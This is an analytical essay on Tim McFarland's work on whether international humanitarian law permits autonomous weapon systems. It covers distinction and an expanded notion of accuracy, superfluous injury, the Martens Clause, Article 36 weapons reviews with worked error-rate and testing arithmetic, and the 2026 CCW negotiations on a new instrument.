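# Tim McFarland on autonomous weapons under weapons law: distinction, superfluous injury and legal reviews

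## Weapons law, targeting law and McFarland's view of autonomy

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Weapons with limited autonomy have been in service for decades. Point-defence systems on warships and around military bases, for example, can detect an incoming missile or aircraft and fire on it automatically. A growing number of militarily advanced states want weapons with much more autonomy, which they hope will make operations more effective, reduce the danger to their own soldiers, and require fewer personnel and less money. Opponents, including the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations active since 2012, have called for a ban before such weapons spread.

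Much of that argument concerns ethics or strategy, but part of it is legal. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs the conduct of armed conflict, and states wrote most of it assuming that humans would aim and fire the weapons. The legal questions are whether IHL already forbids AWS and, if not, what it requires of states that use them.

Tim McFarland is an Australian legal scholar who took a degree in mechanical engineering and worked in information technology before he studied law. His contributor page at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Tim McFarland*, also lists a degree in economics. His 2017 doctorate at Melbourne Law School dealt with the status of AWS under IHL. He held a research fellowship at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, and by July 2020 he was a research fellow in the "Law and the Future of War" group at the University of Queensland's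 law school. He developed his thesis into a book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). Its layout reflects his engineering background, with a chapter of nearly thirty pages on how autonomous machines work before the chapters that apply legal rules to them. Courtney Westphal's review of the book quotes its primary conclusion, that IHL "presents no impenetrable barriers" to the continued development and use of AWS.

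That conclusion has a limited scope, which McFarland sets out in his introduction. He applies the law as it stands and leaves aside proposals for new rules. He uses Additional Protocol I (API) as his framework, the 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, which had 174 parties when he wrote. The United States and Israel are not parties, but many of API's articles restate customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The extent of this overlap is partly disputed. In 2000 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described Article 57's duty to take precautions in attack as customary, but Christopher Greenwood and other scholars have argued that some of the article's provisions go beyond custom.

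He also assumes that no special ban applies to the munition, meaning the gun, missile or other part that does the damage. A chemical weapon with autonomous controls would be just as illegal as one without them, and a weapon with its own legal regime, such as an anti-personnel mine, would need separate study. The assumption isolates the legal effect of autonomy, because if the munition is lawful and the system as a whole is not, autonomy must be the reason. For the same purpose, he concentrates on autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, and considers other functions, such as navigation, only where they contribute to those two.

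McFarland takes no position for or against developing AWS. He writes that a state's decision to pursue a weapon has to rest on considerations far broader than IHL. A reader could therefore accept his finding that existing law leaves room for AWS and still think that states would be unwise to build them or should write new law.

### Weapons law and targeting law

IHL regulates weapons at two levels, and McFarland gives each its own chapter. Weapons law determines whether a weapon is lawful at all, given its nature and intended use, and targeting law governs how a lawful weapon may be used in a particular attack. An ordinary infantry rifle is lawful under weapons law, and it remains so even if a soldier breaks targeting law by deliberately shooting a civilian with it. Conversely, a soldier who fires a prohibited weapon breaks the law even if the target is an enemy barracks with no civilians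 nearby.

Four provisions of API carry most of the weight:

- Article 35(2) prohibits weapons, and ways of fighting, that by their nature cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", which means harm to combatants beyond what military necessity can justify.
- Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with weapons that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires.
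- Article 57 obliges the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions, such as verifying that the target is a military objective and calling the attack off if the expected civilian harm would be excessive.
- Article 36 obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

McFarland reads Article 51(4)(b) and (c) as codifying the customary ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons, although their wording is about attacks, which suggests targeting law. Together with Article 35(2), they supply the main general tests of weapons law. His chapter also covers the Martens Clause, a much older provision that appeals to humanity and the public conscience. Article 57 is part of targeting law. Article 36 requires each state to apply the existing tests, rather than a new one, before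 a weapon reaches the battlefield.

The division matters because many objections to AWS could fall under either weapons law or targeting law. One objection is that a machine will confuse civilians with fighters in a crowded town. If the weapon is designed to hunt warships and recognises them reliably on the open sea, a commander who releases it over a town makes an unlawful attack with a lawful weapon. If the maker built the weapon for towns and it cannot tell civilians from fighters there, the problem is the weapon itself, and no state may lawfully use it for that purpose. Someone who argues that AWS are unlawful as a class has to show that every AWS has a problem of this second kind.

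### The test of normal intended use

Weapons law judges a weapon's nature by its normal intended use, because almost nothing about a weapon is fixed independently of how people use it. Normal intended use means the kind of target, setting and manner of operation for which its makers designed it and for which the state means to employ it. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if, in that use, its operators cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.

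Far-fetched scenarios count neither for nor against a weapon's legality. Soldiers can misuse any weapon, so if a conceivable misuse were enough to condemn one, every weapon would be illegal, including the infantry rifle. Hardly any weapon would be indiscriminate, however, if one imaginable lawful use were enough to clear it. Even an unguided rocket that lands anywhere within several kilometres of its aim point could be fired at a lone enemy camp in an empty desert, where it could hurt only soldiers. The states that negotiated Article 36 in the 1970s recorded a similar understanding that a state must examine the normal or expected use of a weapon, but need not foresee every possible misuse.

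The test concerns an AWS's normal use in its expected setting. An opponent therefore cannot condemn an anti-ship AWS because somebody might release it in a fishing harbour, and a manufacturer cannot defend an AWS meant for street fighting by showing that it performs well on an empty range. Foreseeable problems in the expected setting do count as part of normal use, such as fog that confuses the weapon's sensors in a place where fog is common.

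One weakness of the test is that the state that wants the weapon also describes its intended use, and a narrow description makes the weapon more likely to pass. This hardly matters for a rifle, whose uses are well known. The description of an AWS is much harder to write honestly and completely, because it has to cover what the software may encounter once the operator is no longer directly involved.

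### Machine or stand-in for a soldier

In *Is an Autonomous Weapon System Just a Machine?*, a short essay for his publisher's blog, McFarland (2020) attributes part of the deadlock in the international debate to a disagreement about what an AWS is. Some parties take what he calls a mechanistic view. To them an AWS is a computer-controlled weapon whose control system, however capable, is still the work of human designers, and autonomy is a capacity for self-management that a weapon may have to some degree. The old point-defence systems had a little of it and future weapons will have more. Others take what he calls an anthropomorphic view, seeing AWS as machines that will "step into the shoes" of human operators and should face rules closer to those for the people they replace.

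McFarland's legal analysis rests on the mechanistic premise. Software carries out the steps between activation and firing, but people wrote that software, and other people chose when and where to use the weapon. The legal duties stay with the people who plan and decide on attacks, and with their state. Article 57 fits this reading well because it addresses those who "plan or decide upon an attack", a phrase that describes commanders and staff officers more naturally than a guidance program.

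The legal question depends on which view a lawyer takes. On the mechanistic view, the question is whether a state and its armed forces can meet their existing obligations while using the weapon. On the anthropomorphic view, it is whether the weapon itself can comply with the principles of distinction (attacking only fighters and military objectives) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage).

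The answers can differ for an AWS that finds and destroys tanks and recognises them very reliably, but cannot weigh civilian lives against military gain. It fails as a substitute soldier because proportionality requires that weighing, but it may still be usable as a weapon. A commander who knows that the only vehicles in a stretch of desert are enemy tanks can do the weighing before launch, so the machine does not need to. The same commander could not do it in advance for an attack over a town, and so could not lawfully launch the weapon there.

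The anthropomorphic view has a serious argument behind it. The rules on attack call for judgements about particular people at particular moments, such as whether this man is a civilian or whether that one has just surrendered. With a manually operated weapon, a soldier makes these judgements, and the law sets the standard the soldier has to meet. With an AWS, the commander may never see the target, and only a computation takes place at the decisive moment. If the law attaches its standards to the task, it seems odd for them to lapse because a state has handed the task to a machine. Hughes, in a 2020 thesis, accordingly treats AWS as both weapons and fighters, which keeps the safeguards of both categories.

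Part of this argument is compatible with McFarland's premise. A commander who cannot tell whom the weapon will strike has not verified the target or taken the precautions that Article 57 requires, so the standards still apply, but at the earlier point when the commander decides to launch. This reply depends on the commander knowing how the software will behave, which becomes harder as the software takes on more complex tasks in less familiar surroundings. The reply also does not answer some critics, who hold that a human being must make the final judgement about each target, however well the machine performs. No article of API expressly requires this. Whether its existing rules imply it is disputed, and many of those who want the requirement have asked states to write it into a new treaty. McFarland does not treat the matter as permanently settled. He ends the essay by wondering whether people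 might one day see autonomous systems as something other than human-operated machines.

### Where the treaty talks stand

In the same essay, McFarland wrote that after about seven years of debate in United Nations forums, the participants still could not agree on a definition of AWS. He warned that if the effort stalled, there might be no later chance of comprehensive regulation beyond existing law. More than six years later, no treaty specific to AWS exists.

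The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 parties and a separate protocol for each type of weapon it regulates. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Supporters of a new protocol had some momentum going into its Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had voted for a resolution on 29 October, which he took as evidence of broad support for international controls. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had circulated a draft mandate for fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol due by 2028.

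The conference did not adopt it. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported for Reuters that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Talks ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. They produced a mandate for a group of government experts to "elaborate" an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and left the decision on whether it will be binding until after the drafting. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a critical account of the final night, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and that by half past three "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

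The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Farge adds that some observers and former military officers think states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) traces the impasse to a dispute over whether existing IHL adequately regulates autonomy on the battlefield. Russia contended that existing IHL already governs these weapons. Most participating governments answered that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. McFarland's work supports the view that existing law applies to AWS, which supporters of a new treaty can also accept. It does not support Russia's position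 that this law is enough, because he set aside proposals for new law at the start.

In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Thöni described the experts' task as working out which weapons IHL forbids and which it permits but states could still regulate. McFarland's book addresses the first question, which is a matter of weapons law, under the existing rules.

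## Distinction, accuracy and superfluous injury: is autonomy unlawful in itself?

No rule of IHL specifically addresses AWS, so an AWS with a lawful munition can be unlawful in itself only if it fails one of the general tests of weapons law. Critics most often invoke distinction. In *Weapons Law*, the fifth chapter of his book, McFarland (2020) finds that lawyers need an "expanded understanding of 'accuracy'" to apply that principle to AWS. The steps below reconstruct his argument from the chapter's abstract, the book's index and an article he wrote with three co-authors the same year.

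1. Article 51(4)(b) of API forbids attacks with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. Weapons law asks whether that is true of the weapon in its normal intended use.
2. With an ordinary weapon a person picks the target, so the answer depends on how close the shots land to the point of aim.
3. With an AWS a person describes a kind of target, and the software finds particular objects that match. A missile can land exactly where the software sent it and still destroy a school bus.
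4. Accuracy must therefore include how reliably the system picks the right objects, as well as how reliably it hits them.
5. That reliability differs between systems and between settings, so the mere fact of autonomy does not decide whether a weapon passes.

### From aiming to selecting

Lawyers developed this test by considering inaccurate weapons. The index to McFarland's book lists minimum acceptable accuracy on the same page as Germany's V1 flying bombs and V2 rockets, which could hit London but not a chosen factory or barracks within it. Iraq's Scud missiles of the 1990–91 Gulf War are a harder case. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, argued that the Scud was inaccurate but not unlawful in itself, because Iraq could fire it at troops in open desert and did hit some very large bases without seriously endangering civilians. Firing it at cities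 was unlawful because it could not reliably hit the military objectives inside them. The law sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, and expectations have risen with technology. Schmitt thinks many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today.

Engineers measure this kind of accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of a weapon's shots land. CEP does not measure whether the aim point was the right one, and choosing the wrong one was a problem long before autonomous weapons. *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* notes that American aircraft in Operation Enduring Freedom twice struck ICRC warehouses by mistake. The missiles landed where the crews had aimed them, and the fault lay in the process that had chosen the targets.

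With a human-operated weapon, lawyers look for that kind of fault in people and procedures. An AWS performs part of the targeting process itself, so the same fault can become a property of the weapon. This seems the best reason for McFarland's wider idea of accuracy.

Only part of the targeting process moves inside the weapon, however. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that an operator normally fixes the category of target in advance and the system then searches for members of it, so the two share the work of selection. A wrong engagement may come from a badly defined category as easily as from a recognition error. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly considers first whether the target profile (the description that triggers a strike) matches a military objective, then the sensor, the software and the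 precision of the strike. The ICRC wants new legal limits on AWS, so this wider idea of accuracy is not limited to one side of the debate.

### A worked illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how much the setting matters. Suppose an AWS engages 95% of the military vehicles it encounters and wrongly engages 5% of the civilian ones. The table gives the average results for an area with 100 vehicles.

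| Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct engagements | Wrong engagements | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% |
| 90 | 10 | 85.5 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 0% |

The software is the same in every row. If the system engages a share *h* of the *M* military vehicles and a share *f* of the *C* civilian ones, the share of its engagements that are wrong is *fC* / (*hM* + *fC*). To do as well in the first area as in the second, the system would have to cut *f* from 5% to about 0.06%, an 81-fold improvement. The formula doesn't include CEP, and a more precise missile would only hit the wrongly selected vehicles more reliably.

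A real system's error rates would also change with its surroundings. In their 2020 article, Liivoja, Massingham, McFarland and colleagues give the example of a commander who wants to use a land-based AWS that has passed its weapons review. The system targets armed vehicles but cannot clearly identify people. They find its use legally unproblematic in a secured and patrolled zone without civilians. In farming country with a heavy military presence, where farmers routinely carry guns against predators, the commander may need special settings and parameters. In a dense city with much unrest and crime, using the system would put civilians at significant risk and would be "legally problematic".

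The secured zone corresponds to the last row of the table. The table leaves out a difficulty in the farming country, where the 5% could rise sharply because a truck with a rifle in it resembles the target more than an ordinary truck does. A test result from one place is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the mix of vehicles is the same.

### Some AWS or all of them

Liivoja and colleagues conclude that a particular AWS can break one of the general prohibitions, but that nobody can say this of all AWS. The logic is hard to fault, since a single counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about every AWS. Their counterexample is the Aegis system on warships, whose users have good evidence of how it behaves where they use it. The conclusion is also modest, because it leaves open how many future systems would pass, and an example from the sea does little to address worries about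 machines that hunt people in towns.

Human Rights Watch had made the broader claim in *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report it produced with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. In the passage Schmitt quotes, it predicted that fully autonomous weapons would lack "the ability to sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians". It argued that fighters may wear no uniform and may hide their weapons, and that a machine lacks the human qualities that help a soldier judge another person's intentions.

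Schmitt, who then chaired the international law department at the United States Naval War College, answered that even an AWS that cannot tell civilians from combatants could be lawful in itself. A state could use it against tanks in remote desert, or launch it from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. He also doubted the comparison with people. Crews already fire missiles at aircraft far beyond visual range, and nobody calls those missiles indiscriminate. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

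The desert example defeats the claim that autonomy is always unlawful. The *Vincennes* example is weaker, because human error does not show that a machine would do better. Schmitt's confidence in future sensors was also a forecast, made when he thought such weapons existed only as designs. Recognising a tank has turned out to be easier than determining a person's legal status, which can change within seconds. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which AWS aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violations. Even so, it lists its proposed ban on such weapons among the rules that would be "additional and complementary to existing IHL", which is consistent with McFarland's reading of current law.

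Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, goes further than Schmitt and argues that distinction chiefly governs attacks and only secondarily weapons. If an anti-tank AWS might mistake construction vehicles for armour, he thinks attackers should take care where such vehicles work. In his boldest example, an enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilians inside and an office block next door. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes misidentifies a mop as a rifle. Wood argues that the attacker directs either weapon at the command centre, so the drone's mistakes count as incidental harm. He also argues that choosing the bomb would be illegal because it kills more civilians.

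His comparison makes a strong case for preferring the drone to the bomb. It is less convincing on whether the drone satisfies distinction, because that depends on what counts as the attack. The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack. On that view, the drone attacks a cleaner, while the bomb attacks the building the cleaner is in. McFarland's wider notion of accuracy also fits better with assessing attacks person by person, since a system that shoots perhaps half the civilians it meets selects targets badly, whatever the status of the building.

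### Does the setting leave the "by nature" rule any work?

A weapon's legality depends so heavily on where people use it that Schmitt's version of the rule about a weapon's nature would prohibit rather little. He would condemn an AWS only if there are "no circumstances, given its intended use", in which people can use it discriminately, which he thinks is very unlikely. The ICRC requires that a weapon be capable of lawful use in "all of the normal or expected circumstances". If a state intends to use the vehicle-hunting system in the table both in the desert and in towns, the system passes Schmitt's test because people can use it discriminately in the desert, but fails the ICRC's because they can't use it lawfully in towns.

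The normal-use test that McFarland and his co-authors apply does not settle this case, because both uses are normal. The ICRC's version seems to fit better with a rule meant to stop a bad weapon before anyone fires it. A state could still keep the system if it really gave up the urban use. Schmitt himself says that if an AWS cannot tell civilians from combatants, it must be possible to confine it to places without civilians, either by limiting its range or through programming.

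The rule therefore does prohibit some AWS, including an anti-personnel system that is meant for cities but cannot recognise civilians, and a crude system that nobody can keep out of populated areas. It may matter most for systems whose behaviour nobody can predict in any setting. The ICRC compares using an AWS to "blind firing" when the user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, and considers some systems based on machine learning likely to be indiscriminate by nature. Liivoja and colleagues also accept that a user might never have enough confidence in some AWS to use them lawfully. Wood would instead ask whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission. That is a sensible question for a well-understood AWS, but a commander cannot answer it when nobody can estimate the error rate.

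### Effects that nobody can limit

Article 51(4)(c) deals with a separate problem, weapons whose effects the user cannot limit. Such a weapon can be unlawful even if it strikes exactly the right target. The standard example is a contagious disease released among enemy soldiers that then spreads to everybody else. Schmitt adds the example of an AWS that attacks computer networks shared by soldiers and civilians, using malicious code likely to spread into civilian systems and cause injury or physical damage there.

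In these cases the disease or the code causes the problem, and an autonomous launcher does not add to it. The blast from an ordinary warhead also has the same reach whether a person or a program chose the target. If a system picks the wrong vehicle, that error should be assessed under Article 51(4)(b).

The line is less clear when the number, place and timing of the strikes are uncertain. A swarm of drones may behave in ways its designers did not foresee, and a system that nobody can recall may keep striking after civilians have returned to an area. The ICRC counts such unpredictability as a loss of control over the weapon's effects. Autonomy can then contribute to a breach of Article 51(4)(c), but the cause is the lack of limits, and a system with a firm boundary and a time limit might avoid the breach.

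### Superfluous injury

The case against autonomy is much weaker under Article 35(2) of API, which bans superfluous injury. (Liivoja and colleagues cite the rule as Article 35(3), a misprint, since that paragraph concerns the natural environment.) A bullet does the same damage to the body whether a soldier or a program fired it. Schmitt argues more generally that the rule concerns a weapon's effect on the person it hits, whereas autonomy is a way of engaging a target. An AWS carrying a bomb whose fragments are hard for surgeons to find is unlawful, but the same bomb is also unlawful on a piloted aircraft.

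A harder case is a system that keeps firing at people who are already out of action. Suppose its software fires ten rounds at each soldier it detects without checking whether the first was enough. Every round is lawful ammunition, but the later ones may wound or kill someone who can no longer fight. Such a system closely fits the wording of the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration, an ancestor of the modern rule, which condemned arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men".

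The more obvious rule for this case is Article 41 of API, which forbids attacks on people whom an attacker should recognise as surrendering or as incapacitated and unable to defend themselves. Wood stresses that what an attacker should recognise depends on the information reasonably available. A soldier clearing a trench can hear screams that the pilot of a fast aircraft cannot. He adds that some existing autonomous platforms can detect raised hands and discarded weapons. McFarland also seems to treat the detection of such people partly as a question of accuracy, since his book's index places the subject in the pages on the accuracy of AWS as well as in his later discussion of targeting.

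Article 41 does not fully resolve the problem. A machine gun may also hit a man again after the first bullet has disabled him, but nobody calls the gun unlawful for that, because the gunner can stop. If the ten-round sequence is fixed, the extra wounds are a regular result of the weapon's design in normal use. A lawyer could then reasonably argue that the weapon as a whole causes superfluous injury, even though its ammunition does not. It is therefore safer to say that the munition normally determines the harm, but that software can matter when it controls how much force one person receives. A designer can usually fix this by making the system stop and reassess the target.

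### The Martens Clause

The last general argument against AWS rests on the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague rules of 1899. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) reproduces the 1977 version, under which people in cases that no treaty covers keep the protection of principles derived from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience". On a narrow reading, the clause is a reminder that customary law still binds states where treaties leave a gap. On a broad reading, humanity and public conscience are sources of law in their own right, and a weapon that offends them could be unlawful even if no other rule prohibits it. Some lawyers take a middle course and use the clause to help interpret other rules.

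McFarland devotes about ten of his chapter's 25 pages to the clause and finds that it does not "at present" inhibit the development or use of AWS on either reading. Judging from the index, he probably reasons that the narrow reading needs a customary rule against AWS and that none exists. For the broad reading, he examines human rights, including the right to life, and signs of public opinion such as a 2018 European Parliament resolution and the work of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He probably concludes that such opposition shows concern, but that states remained divided over what it required of them.

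McFarland's co-authored article adds that the clause has had limited relevance to weapons since 1977, when states wrote the general rules into the Additional Protocols. This is not a strong reason by itself, because the same states repeated the clause in API and presumably expected it to do something. The words "at present" matter more, because the votes of 163 countries for a resolution in October 2026 may be better evidence of public conscience than McFarland had in 2020. But those votes do not show that AWS are already illegal, since a state may want new controls because it thinks existing law lacks them.

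Arguments from dignity apply even if machines make no mistakes. Saxon argues that people damage human dignity when they hand important value-based decisions to machines, and that a human should decide when humanity and military necessity conflict. He would allow machines to act without human involvement in more instinctive matters such as close-quarters combat, so even his argument does not rule out every AWS.

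Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume for the sake of argument that AWS follow IHL at least as well as people do. Their objection is that IHL permits soldiers to kill legitimate targets but never obliges them to. They recall George Orwell's account of choosing not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. The law would have allowed the shot, and an AWS would have fired. An army of such systems might always use all the force the law allows. They think the possibility of mercy, or even of a whim, preserves the soldier's humanity and gives the person targeted some hope.

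One difficulty is that a missile in flight cannot show mercy either, and a gunner many kilometres away never sees the man holding up his trousers. McFarland's view of an AWS as a machine under human direction similarly suggests that the commander exercises the choice by deciding whether to launch. That preserves some human choice, but not the one Orwell made, which depended on seeing the man.

Shany and Shereshevsky do not claim that existing IHL clearly prohibits AWS. They suggest the Martens Clause might fill the gap, find more support in human rights law, and warn that states may ignore an obligation that lawyers derive from general principles. They also accept that their objection might be outweighed if AWS greatly reduced the suffering of war, and that it would weaken if engineers could build systems that sometimes held their fire as a person might.

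## What a legal review of an autonomous weapon must assess

No general rule of IHL prohibits every AWS, so each system must be judged separately. Article 36 of API requires the state that wants the weapon to do this, in what lawyers call a weapons review. McFarland considers rigorous reviews crucial for AWS. He also expects them to be harder than ordinary reviews, because the reviewer has to examine decisions that soldiers used to make.

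### The duty under Article 36

The duty applies in peacetime, from the study stage onwards, and covers new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, suggests that a light review is enough while a state is only studying an idea, and expects a more intensive one once development begins. A state that buys a finished weapon must conduct its own review, whatever the manufacturer or another government has concluded. An existing weapon also counts as new if someone materially changes it. Buchan gives the example of software built to defend a state's own networks, which engineers then modify to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks.

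The reviewer must check the weapon against every rule of international law that applies to the state, including human rights law and environmental law as well as IHL. Ethics, cost and military efficiency fall outside the legal review, although a state may examine them for its own reasons. Sanders and Copeland, in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, list three usual recommendations: the weapon is lawful, unlawful, or lawful with restrictions on how soldiers use it.

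Additional Protocol I does not prescribe a procedure for legal reviews. A state may set up a standing committee, assemble one when needed, or assign the work to a single official. Buchan notes that even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser could conduct a review, but he doubts the two of them would know enough to judge complicated AI.

The treaty requires its parties to conduct reviews, but it is uncertain whether customary law requires other states to do so. Buchan identifies only two states outside API that conduct reviews, the United States and Israel. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, while Israel praises reviews without calling them obligatory. McFarland also thinks that no customary duty has formed. Buchan finds a narrower duty in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect IHL and ensure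 respect for it, because he thinks a state cannot do that without checking a weapon before fielding it. But this duty does not apply at the study stage, and it covers only IHL.

Few states appear to conduct these reviews. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 are known to do so. In 2016 the British campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, put the number of states with a known review process at fewer than 30. Some states may keep their reviews secret, but on either count most parties have given no sign that they comply.

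### Why targeting law enters the review

Sanders and Copeland, both legal officers in the Australian Army, use the example of a heavy machine gun. A conventional review examines the gun and its ammunition. It leaves out the rules on surrender, precautions and telling civilians from fighters, because the reviewer presumes that the gunner will obey them. If engineers mount the same gun on an AWS that defends a position by itself, there is no gunner to obey those rules, so the reviewer has to examine them in detail.

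McFarland agrees with William Boothby, a former legal officer in the Royal Air Force, that reviewers of a weapon with autonomous attack technology should apply the usual weapons-law tests and also ask whether the technology and its intended use allow compliance with targeting law. The wording of Article 36 supports this view, since it refers to anything that API prohibits, and API also contains the targeting rules. Reviewers could leave those rules out in the past because people did the targeting.

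The legal duties still rest with people, as Sari and Evans (2026) also stress in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*. So the reviewer must assess whether those responsible for an attack can meet their obligations if they rely on this system.

That question also helps determine which parts of an AWS need review. Sanders and Copeland would focus on the functions that affect compliance with IHL, and examine the vehicle or the radio only so far as it enables or restricts autonomous operation. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. A reviewer who approved the interceptor missile but ignored the software that chooses its targets would leave out most of what needs review.

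Some targeting rules are hard to assess before a weapon is used. Whether expected civilian harm is excessive depends on the value of the particular target and who is nearby, and nobody knows either when the review takes place. Buchan proposes treating the review as "dyadic", meaning that the reviewer attaches conditions and the commander applies them. He imagines an armed vehicle that distinguishes civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist of those conditions. The checklist helps only if the commander can tell whether the conditions hold and can keep the vehicle within them after launch.

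### What tests can show

Sanders and Copeland propose identifying the conditions with a matrix that has a line for each relevant rule. Each line records the data the system needs and how its performance changes with light, smoke, distance and terrain. Their example is a drone that recognises a military objective to the required standard from 300 metres in clear air, but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud. The reviewer would restrict its use accordingly.

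Filling in the matrix takes many tests. To show with 95% confidence that a system wrongly selects fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error, because a system with exactly that error rate would have a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If they divide light, weather, distance, terrain and civilian traffic into four levels each, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, and testing every one to the same standard would take about three million trials. Simulation can supply many of these, but the reviewer must then judge how closely the simulation resembles a battlefield.

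Even this assumes that the testers know which factors matter. The ICRC (2019) warned that AI will leave reviewers unable to predict with reasonable certainty all the outcomes of using a weapon. The uncertainty can come from the design or from the system's interaction with its surroundings. The index to McFarland's book lists exhaustive testing under both risk and weapons reviews, and includes the trade-off between adaptability and predictability in software. This trade-off makes reviews difficult because states want AWS partly for places that nobody can describe fully in advance.

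An average error rate also does not show how a system fails. In the 2022 article *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland singles out three risks of AWS: the behaviour of complex control software, the tendency of automated systems to fail when a problem goes beyond what their developers prepared them for, and "runaway failure" when no person can intervene. Engineers call the second risk brittleness. A brittle system may perform almost perfectly within its test conditions and very badly just outside them, so a reviewer needs to know where those conditions end.

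His book also discusses vulnerabilities that many AWS share. Other soldiers don't usually repeat one tired soldier's mistake, but fifty machines running the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day. Suppose a fault causes each machine to make one wrong engagement an hour. The fleet makes 100 wrong engagements if its operators need two hours to stop it, and five if they need six minutes. The review should therefore assess both the system's error rate and the time needed to stop it.

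Enemies will look for such faults. Buchan describes attackers who alter a school bus's appearance so that a system classifies it as a military transport. Attackers could also tamper with the software during development. Ordinary performance tests reveal little about either danger, so the reviewer needs results from tests in which people tried to deceive the system.

### Explanations and expertise

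Buchan argues that a good test record without a sound technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". That seems too strong for a system that soldiers will use only in the conditions it was tested in, because a large enough sample of tests is good evidence there even if nobody can explain the results. The argument is stronger when the surroundings change. A system that has learned to associate tanks with desert sand could get the same score in desert tests as one that recognises tanks by their shape, but it may fail in snow where the other might still work.

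If no explanation is available, Buchan says the reviewer should impose strict conditions, such as defensive use only, stable surroundings or direct human control throughout. If those conditions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon.

Lawyers cannot judge all this alone. Buchan thinks they need to understand the technology well enough to follow training methods and test results, with help from technical experts who may work for the manufacturer. This makes reviewers depend on the manufacturer in a way that reviewers of rifles rarely did, because the company that wants the sale may also have the best evidence of the software's faults. A state could reduce this dependence by including a right of access to training data and failed test results in the contract.

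Sari and Evans show why that conversation should begin early. Companies drive much of the development of military AI in Britain, but the law of armed conflict does not oblige them to build products that comply with it. The Ministry of Defence could therefore have to choose between an expensive redesign and a legally risky deployment. Sari and Evans want the ministry to work out what the law requires and tell companies in detail what it expects. The section on legal and ethical questions in the ministry's main directive on military AI currently has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law.

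There is less time for these assessments in wartime. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes how each side in Ukraine quickly answers the other's innovations with its own, a pace that strains American policy on weapons reviews. A process that needs months of specialist testing is poorly suited to a drone whose makers change it every few weeks.

### How reliable a machine must be

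After testing, the reviewer must still decide whether the results are good enough, and IHL sets no numerical threshold. Even for human attackers, it has no single wording of the standard for identifying a lawful target. Alan Backstrom and Ian Henderson collected three versions in 2012. The Yugoslavia tribunal required a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful, at least two states required "reasonable certainty" in their rules of engagement, and the San Remo handbook on such rules prescribed identification by sight or by certain technical means.

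McFarland asks whether subjective standards such as reasonable belief can or should apply to machines. A court applying that standard examines what one person had reason to think at one moment, while a test measures how often a system errs over many trials. The San Remo approach is easier to build into a machine, since a designer can require matching results from two different sensors before the weapon fires, but both results can be wrong.

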